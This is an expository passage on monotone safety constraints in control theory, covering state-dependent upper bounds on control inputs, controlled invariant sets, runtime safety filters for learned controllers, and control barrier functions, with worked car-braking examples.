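# Monotone safety constraints and state-dependent upper bounds on control inputs

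## What does it mean for safety to be monotone in a control input?

A monotone safety constraint is a safety requirement under which a smaller control input is never less safe than a larger one. The control input is whatever a controller chooses, such as the throttle of a car or the charging current into a battery. Under such a constraint, the largest safe input in any given situation separates the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. This limit is a state-dependent upper bound because it changes with the situation. For example, a car can safely use more throttle on an empty road than behind a truck. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that uses feedback to control machines and processes. It is particularly useful for learned controllers, whose outputs nobody can fully guarantee in advance.

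A car is approaching a stopped obstacle on a straight road. If it can accelerate gently for the next half second and still stop in time afterwards, it can also hold its speed or brake, gently or hard, because each of those choices leaves it slower and farther from the obstacle than accelerating would. If one acceleration is safe, so is every smaller one. We therefore only need to find the largest safe acceleration, which depends on the gap and the speed. With a long gap and a low speed, full engine power may be safe. As the car closes in, the limit drops to zero and then below it, so the car has to brake. The limit equals full braking at the last moment from which the car can still stop, and after that no input is safe.

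### States, inputs and an order on them

The state x describes the system now; for the car, it consists of the gap and the speed. The controller chooses the control input u, here the acceleration. The disturbance d is whatever the controller cannot choose, such as another driver's behaviour. The model f gives the state one time step later, f(x, u, d). Saoud and Arcak (2023), in *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems*, use this form for a car following another, with half-second steps, and treat the leader's speed as a disturbance anywhere from 0 to 15 m/s. Smith, Saoud and Arcak, in *Monotonicity-Based Symbolic Control for Safety in Driving Scenarios*, instead include the leader's speed in the state and treat the torque on the leader's wheels as the disturbance. If the leader's speed is part of the state, the limit on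 the input can be higher when the leader is fast, whereas if that speed is a disturbance, the limit has to be safe even for a leader that is standing still.

The safe set contains the states that satisfy the safety requirement at this moment. For the car, these are the states with a gap greater than zero. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead call this the constraint set, and use "safe set" for a smaller set in which the system can also remain.

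When states have two components, it is not always obvious which of two states is smaller, so a partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A car with a longer gap and a lower speed than another car is clearly safer. A car with a longer gap and a higher speed may or may not be, and the order does not rank that pair. By convention "lower" means safer, so a longer gap counts as lower. Saoud and Arcak follow this convention by replacing the gap h with z = −h and flipping the sign of the leader's speed, so that a fast leader is a low disturbance. Smith and colleagues build the convention into the order itself. In their model, one state is lower than another if its gap is at least as long, the car's own speed is no higher and the leader's speed is no lower.

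If a lower set contains a point, it also contains every lower point. The car's safe set is a lower set, since a state with a positive gap stays acceptable if the gap grows and the speed falls. Adding a speed limit, as Saoud and Arcak do, doesn't change this, but adding a minimum speed would if the car could fall below it. Their requirement includes a minimum speed of zero, but the car in their model cannot roll backwards, so the set remains a lower set. The small race-track vehicle that Wang and colleagues use as their running example must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so braking at 0.1 m/s breaks the requirement. The vehicle also has a second input, its angular acceleration, and on a winding track neither more nor less of it is safer in general.

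Monotonicity is a property of a system together with a requirement. In the left-turn problem that Smith and colleagues study, the same car with the same engine needs an upper limit on torque if it waits for an oncoming vehicle to pass, because too much torque is dangerous, and a lower limit if it goes first, because too little torque is dangerous.

In a monotone system, lower states, inputs and disturbances lead to lower next states. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) describe this property as qualitative, because an engineer who doesn't have the equations may still know from physics that raising an input cannot lower the response. They add that many important systems lack the property because some of their variables inhibit or compete with one another.

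Some work assumes an ordering of safety directly, without using the dynamics. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) assumes that, of two cars that differ in initial speed, the slower one is at least as likely to avoid a collision. The ordering need not follow a quantity's raw value. For another quantity, which is safest near the middle of its range, the paper ranks states on each side of the midpoint by how close they are to it.

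### Safe now, and able to stay safe

An input can leave the next state in the safe set and still make a later crash inevitable, so a definition of a safe input has to look further than one step ahead. For the car, a one-step test would check at every step whether the gap will still be positive half a second later. Far from the obstacle, any throttle passes this test, so a controller designed to arrive early will accelerate. Inputs keep passing until the gap is about as short as the distance the car covers in half a second, and by then braking can't prevent the crash.

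Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme case of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It satisfies the requirement because it has not hit anything, but no driver would call it safe. Similarly, in their aircraft example, a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft may be just outside that distance but closing too fast to turn away. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues observe in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that a car steered at the wrong angle for a fraction of a second in a bend does not leave the road at once, but may reach a position where leaving it is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this delay between a harmless-looking action and the harm as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

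The remedy is to aim for a better set. A controlled invariant set is a subset of the safe set in which some choice of inputs keeps the state for ever, whatever the disturbance. For the car and the stopped obstacle, the pairs of gap and speed from which full braking stops the car in time form such a set. "For ever" sounds like something that nobody could check, but Saoud and Arcak prove that a one-step condition is equivalent. A subset K of the safe set is controlled invariant exactly if

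for every x in K there is an available input u such that f(x, u, d) is in K for every possible d.

If the condition holds, the controller can pick such an input at every step and keep the state in K forever. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because an input that keeps the state in one of the sets also keeps it in the union. There is therefore a largest controlled invariant set, K*, which contains all the others and which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel. It consists of exactly the states from which some controller could keep the system safe.

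K* depends on the hardware as well as on the requirement. Stronger brakes enlarge it and larger disturbances shrink it, even though the safe set, "do not touch the obstacle", stays the same. Safety margins set on paper can therefore be wrong, because two vehicles that must obey the same distance rule may need quite different throttle limits.

### The safe-input set and its upper end

With K* in hand, the definition of a safe input is short. The safe-input set of a state x contains every input that, applied now, leaves the next state in K* under every disturbance:

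Safe(x) = { u ∈ U : f(x, u, d) ∈ K* for every d ∈ D },

where U holds the available inputs and D the possible disturbances. A constraint that asks only for a next state in the safe set is looser, since K* lies inside the safe set, and the inputs that pass the looser test but not this one are those that lead to states with no way out.

In general, Safe(x) can have any shape. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right but cannot stop in front of it, the safe steering angles form two separate ranges, and the angles between them lead to a collision. With several inputs, the set may be a curved region that changes from state to state. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) treats general safe sets as regions in the joint space of states and actions, and notes that learning all of the largest safe region from experience takes a great many samples and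 is often unnecessary.

Choosing a good input from such a set is at least as hard as learning the set. Wabersich and colleagues define the ideal solution as an optimisation problem: among all future input signals that keep the system safe at all times, find the one that departs least from the controller's desired inputs. They explain that a machine can rarely solve this problem because the future desired inputs are unknown, some starting states have no solution, and the total departure over an infinite future may be infinite. Practical methods approximate the problem, often by solving a smaller optimisation at every control step.

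The monotone case removes most of this work. A safety requirement is a monotone safety constraint if Safe(x) is a lower set for every x in K*, that is, if

u ∈ Safe(x) and u′ ≤ u together imply u′ ∈ Safe(x), for every available u′.

For a single input, such as acceleration, Safe(x) is then an interval that starts at the lowest available input and ends at the maximal safe input, ū(x). If the interval includes its upper endpoint, which requires some conditions on the system, an input u is safe exactly when u ≤ ū(x), so checking it takes one comparison instead of a search.

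Every state in K* has at least one safe input, by the definition of K*, and a lower set that contains any input also contains the lowest one. Full braking is therefore safe in every state from which the car can be kept safe, so it can serve as the fallback when no other input is known to be safe. *Efficient Synthesis for Monotone Transition Systems and Directed Safety Specifications* uses a related shortcut and computes the largest controlled invariant set from the lowest inputs alone.

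Smith and colleagues measured how much computer memory this structure saves. For their left-turn problem, they stored one controller for waiting and one for going first, on a grid of states and torques. A table of the upper and lower torque bounds for each state took 254.2 KB for either controller. A table of every safe torque took 8,744.2 KB for waiting and 4,706.4 KB for going first, about 34 and 19 times as much. A finer grid of torques would lengthen the lists of safe torques, but each state would still need only two bounds.

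When inputs are limited on both sides, monotonicity can similarly reduce the checks for a whole range of inputs to two. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) derives a lowest and a highest input, and shows that any input between them leads, after two steps, to a state between the states those two inputs would produce. The result assumes, among other things, monotone dynamics and a smooth actuator response. According to the paper, disturbances can upset the ordering, so it examines each component of the state separately.

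### Why a learned controller needs the limit

Training adjusts a learned controller, usually a neural network, to do well in the states that come up during training, but it sets no upper bound on the controller's output in other states. A network that has braked properly behind ten thousand cars may still accelerate behind the next one, and inspecting its weights rarely reveals this beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues note that such controllers are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee. They contrast this with commercial aviation, where strict proof of safety is required for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

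A runtime filter avoids the difficulty. It sits between the controller, which may be a network or a person, and the actuator. It passes on the inputs that it can show to be safe and changes the rest. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, until an automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system neither had nor needed information about why the pilot flew as he did. For the same reason, engineers can keep a verified filter unchanged when someone retrains or enlarges the controller behind it.

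Wang and colleagues describe a filter as having three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed input, and a rule for stepping in. Filters build these parts in different ways, but with a monotone constraint and a single input, all three can be very simple. The fallback is the lowest input. The monitor compares the proposed input u with ū(x), and the rule for stepping in is to apply the smaller of the two, min(u, ū(x)). The filter leaves a proposal below the limit unchanged, however strange it looks, and reduces one above it only to ū(x), so the car keeps as much of the requested acceleration as is safe. The guarantee holds only if the system starts inside K*. If somebody switches the filter on when the car is two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, it can only apply full braking, which won't prevent the crash.

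## When does a largest safe input exist in every state?

The filter min(u, ū(x)) works only if, in every state of K*, the safe inputs form a lower set with a largest element. An engineer with a model could check this state by state, but it is usually easier to derive it from the monotonicity of the dynamics f. Some parts of the derivation need stronger monotonicity assumptions than others.

### Four classes of monotone dynamics

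Saoud and Arcak sort systems into four classes according to which quantities f is monotone in. Each formula in the table gives the next state, where x, u and d may be any real numbers. In the table, "rises" means "never falls".

| Class | f rises with | A system in the class | A system outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State monotone | x | x + ud·sin(ud) | u + d − x |
| Control-state monotone | x and u | x + u + d² | x + ud·sin(ud) |
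| Disturbance-state monotone | x and d | x + u² + d | x + u + d² |
| Control-disturbance-state monotone | x, u and d | x + u + d | x + u² + d |

The last class, which we call "fully monotone" for short, contains the monotone systems of the previous section. The system u + d − x belongs to none of the classes, because a higher state leads to a lower next state. The system x + u² + d is not fully monotone, because raising u from −1 to 0 lowers the next state by 1. It would be fully monotone if we ranked inputs by their distance from zero, so a system's class depends on the chosen order as well as on the dynamics.

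In *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems*, Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) assume order only in the state when they verify that a system stays safe under unknown disturbances, but in both the state and the input when they design a controller.

### From ordered dynamics to a largest safe input

Four short proofs derive ū(x) and its main property from ordered dynamics. All four assume that the safe set is a lower set.

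If f is state monotone, K* is a lower set. Let H contain every state that is at or below some state of K*. H lies inside the safe set, because the safe set is a lower set. Now take a state x in H and a state x′ in K* with x ≤ x′. Some input u keeps the system in K* from x′, whatever the disturbance. If we apply the same u in x, state monotonicity gives

f(x, u, d) ≤ f(x′, u, d) ∈ K* for every d,

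so the next state is in H. H therefore satisfies the one-step condition and is controlled invariant. Since K* contains every controlled invariant set, it contains H, and with it every state below one of its own. For the car, this means that if some controller can save a car with a 40-metre gap at 15 m/s, some controller can also save one with a 50-metre gap at 12 m/s.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-step version of this argument. It shows that, for any lower set, the states from which some input keeps the system in the set for one more step also form a lower set. This version also requires order only in the state.

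If f also rises with u, Safe(x) is a lower set. Suppose u is safe in x and u′ is an available input with u′ ≤ u. Then f(x, u′, d) ≤ f(x, u, d) for every d. The right-hand side is in K*, and K* is a lower set, so the left-hand side is in K* too and u′ is safe. The disturbances need no order, because d is the same on both sides of the inequality.

If the system is not monotone in the input, some inputs below the largest safe one may be unsafe, even when K* is a lower set. One example is the system whose next state is x + ud·sin(ud), with d fixed at 1, inputs from 0 to 2π, and the requirement x ≤ 1. K* contains every x ≤ 1, because the input 0 leaves the state unchanged. From x = 0, inputs up to about 1.11 are safe, those between about 1.11 and 2.77 are unsafe, and those from about 2.77 to 2π are safe again. The largest safe input is therefore 2π, but keeping the input below 2π does not guarantee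 safety.

Next, we show that the range of safe inputs includes its upper end. Suppose there is a single input, taken from a closed interval, f is continuous, and K* is closed, meaning it contains its boundary. Then for a fixed disturbance d, the inputs that lead into K* form a closed set. Safe(x) is the intersection of these sets over all d, so it is also closed. It is bounded because the interval is, and nonempty because x is in K*. It therefore has a largest element, ū(x).

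K* is closed if f is continuous, the available inputs form a closed interval, and the safe set is closed. To see why, take states x₁, x₂, … in K* that approach a state x, and choose a safe input for each. Some subsequence of these inputs approaches an available input u. By continuity, f(x, u, d) is a limit of states in K* for every d. All limits of states in K* lie in the safe set because it is closed, so adding them to K* gives another controlled invariant set. K* contains every controlled invariant set, so it already contains these limits.

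Saoud and Arcak prove a similar result but do not list a closed safe set among its conditions, and without that condition the result is false. For example, take a system whose next state is x + u, with inputs from −1 to 1 and the requirement x < 1. K* contains every x below 1 but not 1 itself, so it is not closed. From x = 0.5, every input below 0.5 is safe and 0.5 is not, so there is no largest safe input. The same problem arises when the car must keep a gap greater than zero. An engineer can fix it by requiring a gap of at least ten centimetres, or by letting the controller choose from a finite list of inputs, since a finite set always has a largest element.

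Finally, ū(x) never rises as x rises. Let x ≤ x′, with both states in K*, and let u be safe in x′. Then f(x, u, d) ≤ f(x′, u, d) ∈ K* for every d, so u is also safe in x, and therefore ū(x) ≥ ū(x′). The limit for one state is also valid in every lower state, though it may be stricter than necessary. It gives no limit for a state that is not comparable with the first under the order, such as one with a longer gap and a higher speed.

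The fully monotone system x + u + d shows all four results at once. Let u range from −2 to 3 and d from 0 to 1, and require x ≤ 10. The input −2 lowers x by at least 1 at every step, so K* is the whole safe set. An input is safe if x + u + 1 ≤ 10, which gives

ū(x) = min(3, 9 − x).

The limit is 3 up to x = 6 and then falls steadily to −1 at x = 10. Monotonicity determines the shape of K* but does not guarantee that K* is nonempty. If the disturbance could reach 3, for example, x could rise by 1 at every step even under the lowest input. No controller could then keep x below 10 forever, so K* would be empty and there would be no bound to compute.

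Two runs of a system may also lose their order if both stay at the limit ū. Saoud and Arcak show that two runs of a fully monotone system stay in order if the controller applies lower inputs in lower states, but ū allows higher inputs there. Suppose two cars drive at their limits, starting at the same speed but with a longer gap in front of one. The car with the longer gap may accelerate harder. Half a second later it has both the longer gap and the higher speed, so the order no longer ranks the two. Both cars are still safe because each step ends in K*, but simulating only the highest and lowest starting states is not enough to predict how such a car will move.

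### The lowest input decides which states are in K*

In a fully monotone system with a lowest available input, u_min, and a highest disturbance, d_max, a single run is enough to tell whether a state belongs to K*. K* is exactly the set of states from which the system never leaves the safe set if u_min and d_max act at every step.

To prove that R contains K*, suppose the system starts in a state of K*. Some input is safe there, so u_min is too, and the next state is in K* under every disturbance, including d_max. The same holds at every later step, so the run stays in K* and therefore in the safe set.

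For the converse, we apply u_min at a state x in R. Under d_max the next state is y = f(x, u_min, d_max), which is in R because the run from y is the remainder of the run from x. Any other disturbance leads to a state at or below y. From there, u_min and d_max produce a run that is never higher than the one from y, so it also stays in the safe set. Every possible next state is therefore in R, so R is controlled invariant and K* contains it.

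Saoud and Arcak's theorem allows for several lowest inputs and several highest disturbances. They prove that discarding all other inputs and disturbances does not change K*. When there is only one lowest input and one highest disturbance, the theorem reduces to the result above.

For their car, the single run is full braking towards a stationary leader. The car weighs 1,370 kg and can brake with a force of 4,031.9 newtons. With their figures for rolling resistance and air drag, it stops from 15 m/s in about 37.3 metres, so a slightly longer gap at that speed should be in K*. Saoud and Arcak find that a gap of 37.5 metres at 15 m/s is in K*. The run is easy to check because it ends when the car stops. If a system never comes to rest, one needs another way to show that the run stays safe forever, for instance by proving that it returns to a state no higher than an earlier one.

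Once the controller applies the lowest input, it needs no measurements to keep the system safe. A car that starts in K* can brake fully with its sensors switched off and will still stop in time. The controller needs measurements to use larger inputs safely, since the upper bound ū(x) depends on the state.

### What a single input needs

Monotone dynamics are sufficient for a bound but not necessary. For a single input u, Safe(x) is a lower set exactly when raising u over its available range, with the state held fixed, changes the input's safety at most once, from safe to unsafe. This condition is called single crossing. If it holds in every state of K*, and the range of safe inputs includes its upper end, then ū(x) exists throughout K*, regardless of the rest of the dynamics.

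The system with next state u − x/2 has this property but belongs to none of the four classes. Let u range from −1 to 1 and require x ≤ 1. From a state below −4, even the lowest input gives a next state above 1. From a state between −4 and 1, the next state is never below −1.5, so it only has to stay at or below 1. K* is therefore the interval from −4 to 1. An input is safe there exactly when u ≤ 1 + x/2, which gives ū(x) = min(1, 1 + x/2).

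A filter could use this bound unchanged, although the system lacks two of the properties proved earlier. K* is not a lower set, since it contains −4 but not −5. And ū increases with the state, from −1 at x = −4 to 1 at x = 0, so a limit computed for one state can be too high to be safe in a lower one.

Single crossing is therefore a weaker assumption than monotone dynamics, but it takes more work to verify. With monotone dynamics, one argument about f covers all states, and input limits that are safe at a higher state remain safe at lower ones. With single crossing alone, the engineer has to establish the property state by state or find another argument that covers every state. Single crossing is still enough for the fallback result, K* = R, in one case, when there are no disturbances, because the lowest input is safe throughout K* and the remainder of a safe run is itself a safe run.

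Some published guarantees depend on how the input acts and require less monotonicity in the rest of the system. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* assumes that inputs act through channels that are either monotone or affine, meaning in the affine case that each additional unit of input shifts the next state by the same amount. An affine channel alone does not guarantee the kind of upper bound discussed here, because a requirement such as the race-track vehicle's minimum speed can still make too little input unsafe. For systems without such channels, the paper suggests more conservative methods, such as computing an invariant set directly.

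### Several inputs have a frontier instead of a maximum

Suppose two chargers share one cable, which can carry a total current c(x) that depends on how warm the cable is. The charging currents u₁ and u₂ cannot be negative, and they are safe if

u₁ + u₂ ≤ c(x).

The safe pairs form a lower set, since reducing either current keeps the sum below c. But there is no largest safe pair. Either charger may draw the full current c if the other draws nothing, so a largest safe pair would have to be at least (c, c), which would load the cable with twice what it can carry. The set instead has a frontier of maximal points, which are safe pairs that no other safe pair exceeds. Here they are the pairs with u₁ + u₂ = c.

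Giving each charger its own fixed limit restores a simple upper bound but rejects some safe pairs. With limits of c/2 each, every permitted pair is safe, but the filter rejects (0.8c, 0.1c), which loads the cable to only 90 per cent. The safe pairs fill a triangle of area c²/2, and a rectangle of fixed limits inside it covers at most c²/4, so even the best limits exclude half of the safe pairs. The loss grows with the number of inputs. The best fixed limits keep about 22 per cent of the safe combinations for three chargers and less than 4 per cent for five.

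A less wasteful filter lets one limit depend on the other input. Once the first charger draws u₁, the second may draw up to c(x) − u₁. Sonmez and colleagues use the same idea for sets of states. They pick one component and store its highest value in the set for each combination of the others. They prove that this value never rises as the other components rise. An engineer could store a lower set of inputs in the same way, but the filter would still need a rule for which charger gets current first. The safety requirement does not determine that rule, and a system with a single input does not need one.

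If each input has its own constraint, as with two chargers on separate cables, the set of safe pairs is a rectangle, and its upper corner is the largest safe input. The fallback, (0, 0), is below every other pair, so it is the unique lowest input even when there is no single largest safe input.

Frontiers also appear when engineers divide a large network into parts and ask how much inflow from its neighbours each part can tolerate. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) reports that earlier work had reduced this question to a binary search in several dimensions for monotone systems with requirements that respect the order. That search cannot be used for the constrained linear systems studied in the paper, because they are not monotone in general.

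### From traffic lights to directed specifications

Angeli and Sontag extended monotonicity to systems with control inputs in *Monotone Systems with Inputs and Outputs*, which treats continuous time and allows orders in which some components count upwards and others downwards. Their systems respect an order on the inputs, as do the systems in the first papers on safety control that followed. This assumption is natural for many machines but does not fit traffic lights, because a junction can give green to either the north–south road or the east–west road, and neither setting is lower than the other.

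*Safety Control of Positive Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (Sadraddini and Belta, 2016) therefore drops the order on the inputs and keeps it for states and disturbances. The state is the number of vehicles on each road, the disturbance is the number of vehicles that enter from outside, and the safe set is a lower set free of congestion. The safe set also has to exclude congestion to keep the dynamics monotone, because a full road can hold up the traffic behind it, including vehicles bound for another road, so that more vehicles in one place lead to fewer in another. The dynamics need to be monotone only inside the safe set.

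Instead of a lowest input, one can look for an s-sequence, which is a finite sequence of inputs that keeps the system safe against the highest disturbance and ends in a state at or below the one in which it began. The controller can then repeat the sequence forever without sensors, because a run that starts lower stays lower, and a smaller disturbance can only lower it further. The states at or below at least one state that the sequence visits form a controlled invariant set.

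A switched system from Saoud and Arcak shows how this works without an ordered input. It has two modes, and its state grows without limit if the controller stays in either one. Under the highest disturbance, mode 2 takes the state (50, 25) to a state below (25, 50). From (25, 50), mode 1 leads below (36, 31), and from (36, 31) it leads below (50, 25). Repeating the modes 2, 1, 1 therefore keeps the system bounded, though neither mode alone would serve as a fallback. In a fully monotone system, by contrast, we can replace every input in an s-sequence with the lowest one. This raises no state along the run, so the new sequence still ends at or below its start, and the fallback is a single input held forever.

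An s-sequence is sufficient for safety. Sadraddini and Belta also show that it is almost necessary if the safe set is bounded and a larger disturbance always raises the next state by some minimum amount. In that case, if no s-sequence exists, very likely no controller can keep the system safe. Failing to find one in practice is weaker evidence, because a computer can search only up to some length, and longer sequences soon require too much computation.

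*Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017), by the same two researchers, extends the theory to requirements about time, such as reaching one region within ten steps and another after it. It allows only conditions that remain true when components of the state fall, so the starting states from which some controller can meet a requirement with a deadline form a lower set, as K* does. The paper proves that if any controller can meet such a requirement, even one that reacts to measurements, a fixed sequence of inputs can too. Instead of a full order on the disturbances, it assumes only that one disturbance is the worst in every state and under every input, like the inflow at rush hour. The fallback result for fully monotone systems also needs only this assumption.

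Requirements of this kind are called directed specifications. If a history of the system satisfies one, so does every history that is lower at each moment. The simplest example is staying in a lower safe set. In *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026) call such requirements lower-closed and include among them the requirement that the system eventually reach a lower set or settle in it.

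Their paper also applies upper bounds to the finite models, or abstractions, that computers use to search for controllers. An earlier method required that, for each input allowed in the finite model, at least one input at or below it works in the real system. Saoud and colleagues require that every available input at or below it works. A controller found on the finite model then gives the real system a range of permitted inputs in each state, from which a learned controller could choose. They pair this model with a second, more optimistic one. If the search on the second model finds no controller, none exists for the real system.

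## How is the bound computed from a known model?

Because the safe inputs in a state form an interval, an engineer can find ū(x) by testing whether a few individual inputs are safe. The test can be a simulation of the fallback, a formula derived from a control barrier function, or a look-up in a table of K*. These methods differ in how much they compute in advance and how close they come to the true limit.

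### One run and a bisection

In a fully monotone system with a lowest input and a highest disturbance, a single simulation can test whether a candidate input u is safe. The simulation applies u for one step and the fallback input at every later step, with the disturbance at its highest throughout. Because the fallback is the safest input, u is safe if and only if the run stays in the safe set.

The search first tests the two ends of the input range. If the lowest input fails, the state is outside K* and no input is safe. If the highest input passes, it is the limit. Otherwise the limit lies between them, and the search repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval. A midpoint that passes becomes the new lower end, and one that fails becomes the new upper end. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s², the interval starts 10 m/s² wide, and ten trials shrink it to less than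 0.01 m/s², since 10/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098. The filter should use the lower end of the final interval, which has passed the test, so that the rounding error can only make the limit slightly too strict.

The procedure depends on the safe inputs forming an interval. In the earlier example x + ud·sin(ud), the search for x = 0 would stop immediately at the highest input, 2π, and miss the unsafe inputs below it.

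The simulations take little computation if the fallback brings the system to rest quickly. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 3.3 seconds, or seven half-second steps, so ten trials take about 80 evaluations of the model.

Engineers also use backup runs for systems that are not monotone. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) builds a controlled invariant set from the runs of a backup controller that updates at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. The engineer has to choose that controller, and a poor choice gives a set much smaller than K*. The predictive filters that Wabersich and colleagues describe instead search at every step for a plan that begins with the proposed input and ends in a set already known to be safe. On a model of an inverted pendulum, a filter that planned 20 steps ahead interfered less than the other practical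 filters in their comparison, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running. A fully monotone system needs no search, since the best backup plan is always the lowest input.

### The limit for a braking car

For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, the same test can be solved by hand. The car has speed v and gap h. It accelerates at a for a time T, then brakes at b until it stops. Its speed after the first phase is w = v + aT. It covers (v + w)T/2 in that phase and w²/(2b) while braking, so the input a is safe if

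(v + w)T/2 + w²/(2b) ≤ h.

The gap shrinks until the car stops, so this condition on the final gap also covers every moment before it. Multiplying by 2b gives a quadratic inequality in w, with the solution

w ≤ [−bT + √(b²T² − 4bTv + 8bh)] / 2.

The largest safe acceleration brings the car to this speed in time T. It is (w − v)/T, with w at its upper limit, or the engine's maximum acceleration if that is smaller.

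For v = 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.5 s, a gap of 50 metres limits w to 21.8 m/s, so the car may accelerate at up to about 3.6 m/s². At 40 metres, w may be at most 19.05 m/s, so the car has to brake at 1.9 m/s² or harder. At 33.3 metres, w may be at most 17 m/s, which limits the acceleration to −6 m/s², or full braking. This gap equals the stopping distance v²/(2b), so the state lies on the edge of K*. With any shorter gap, the car hits the obstacle even under full braking.

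Bisection finds the same limits without the algebra. At 40 metres, the first midpoint, −1 m/s², fails because the car would need 41.6 metres to stop. The next, −3.5 m/s², passes because the car would need 37.3 metres. After ten trials, the lower end of the interval is −1.908, while the exact limit is −1.903. The formula would be wrong for a model with air drag, a gearbox or brakes that take time to respond, but bisection would work unchanged as long as the model is fully monotone.

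The formula holds only if the car is still moving after half a second (w ≥ 0). Within K*, this condition can fail only at speeds below bT = 3 m/s, where a short gap may force the car to stop during the step. In that case the limit is −v²/(2h), the constant braking that stops the car exactly at the end of the gap.

When the leader is moving, the worst disturbance is its hardest braking, b_L. From a speed v_L, the leader then travels another v_L²/(2b_L) before it stops. If b_L is at least b, adding this distance to the gap h gives the right limit. For example, a gap of 31.25 metres behind a leader that drives at 15 m/s and can also brake at 6 m/s² allows the same 3.6 m/s² as a gap of 50 metres to a stopped obstacle. If the leader's brakes are weaker than the follower's, the two cars may be closest while both are still moving. The formula does not detect a collision at that point because it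 compares only the final positions, but a simulation that checks the gap throughout the run does.

### A formula from a control barrier function

A control barrier function B is nonnegative on a region in which the system should remain and negative outside it. The controller has to keep B from falling too fast, according to the condition

dB/dt ≥ −α(B),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region, B may fall quickly, but at the edge, where B = 0, it may not fall at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses conditions of this kind to keep a car at a safe distance from a leader whose speed varies.

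The method works in continuous time and requires the input to enter the dynamics linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. In this equation f(x) is a rate of change and not the next state. The rate of change of B then has two parts,

dB/dt = L_f B + L_g B · u,

where L_f B is the rate when the input is zero, and L_g B is the change in that rate for each unit of input. Both depend on the state. Inserting this into the condition and solving for u means dividing by L_g B. If L_g B is negative, the division reverses the inequality and gives an upper bound:

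u ≤ (L_f B + α(B)) / (−L_g B).

If L_g B is positive, the same steps give a lower bound, u ≥ −(L_f B + α(B)) / L_g B. If L_g B is zero, the input has no immediate effect on B, and the condition holds or fails regardless of the input. A barrier function therefore gives a state-dependent upper bound in the sense used here only if L_g B is never positive on the region.

For the inverted pendulum of Wabersich and colleagues, L_g B changes sign. With their barrier function, it is negative when the angular velocity (in radians per second) is greater than minus the angle (in radians), and positive when the angular velocity is less. Torque has an upper limit in one of these regions and a lower limit in the other, because a falling pendulum needs a push in the direction opposite to its fall.

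A filter of this type generally solves a quadratic program at every step to find the permitted input closest to the proposed one. With a single input and a single condition, the solution can be written down directly, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) does for a car that receives data from vehicles ahead. If L_g B is negative, the solution is the smaller of the proposed input and the upper bound. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) switches between this formula and its counterpart for positive L_g B, and leaves the proposed input unchanged if L_g B is zero.

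For the car, a natural choice is B = h − v²/(2b), the gap that would remain after full braking. The gap changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate a, so

dB/dt = −v − (v/b)a.

Hence L_f B = −v and L_g B = −v/b, which is negative whenever the car is moving. With α(B) = γB, the upper bound becomes

a ≤ b(γB/v − 1).

At 20 m/s and a gap of 50 metres, B is 16.7 metres. The upper limit on acceleration is −1 m/s² for γ = 1 and +4 m/s² for γ = 2.

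The two limits differ because the engineer can choose γ. If the car always drives at its limit, B shrinks exponentially at the rate γ, so a small γ makes the car approach the obstacle cautiously. With γ = 1, it has to brake at 50 metres although it could safely accelerate. In a cruise-control simulation with a stopping-distance constraint, *Optimal Control Barrier Functions* (2024) likewise finds that a linear α makes the car brake earlier than necessary. In continuous time, every positive γ is safe because the limit at B = 0 is always −b. In the interior of K*, the set alone does not limit the input, because a controller that reacts instantly can apply any input for a short enough time.

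Choosing B takes more care than choosing γ. Setting B = h, the gap itself, gives no limit on a, because the gap's rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, and L_g B is therefore zero. A common remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice. The first step requires v ≤ γ₁h, which keeps h from falling too fast, and the second uses γ₁h − v as the barrier function. At the edge of this smaller region, the car must satisfy a ≤ −γ₁v. With γ₁ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, it would have to brake at 20 m/s², more than three times as hard as it can. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes this conflict for cruise control, where the barrier condition and the braking limit can become incompatible as two vehicles get close. A γ₁ of 0.3 would avoid the conflict at speeds up to 20 m/s, but the car would then need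 a gap of 66.7 metres at that speed, twice its stopping distance. The function h − v²/(2b) avoids the conflict without the extra gap, because it already includes the braking limit b.

For a car, the stopping distance gives a good barrier function. Wabersich and colleagues consider finding one for more complicated systems an open research question, especially when inputs are limited. Even for the pendulum, a standard exercise, their barrier function covered a notably smaller region than the largest possible. Some researchers learn the function from data instead.

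### When the input is held between updates

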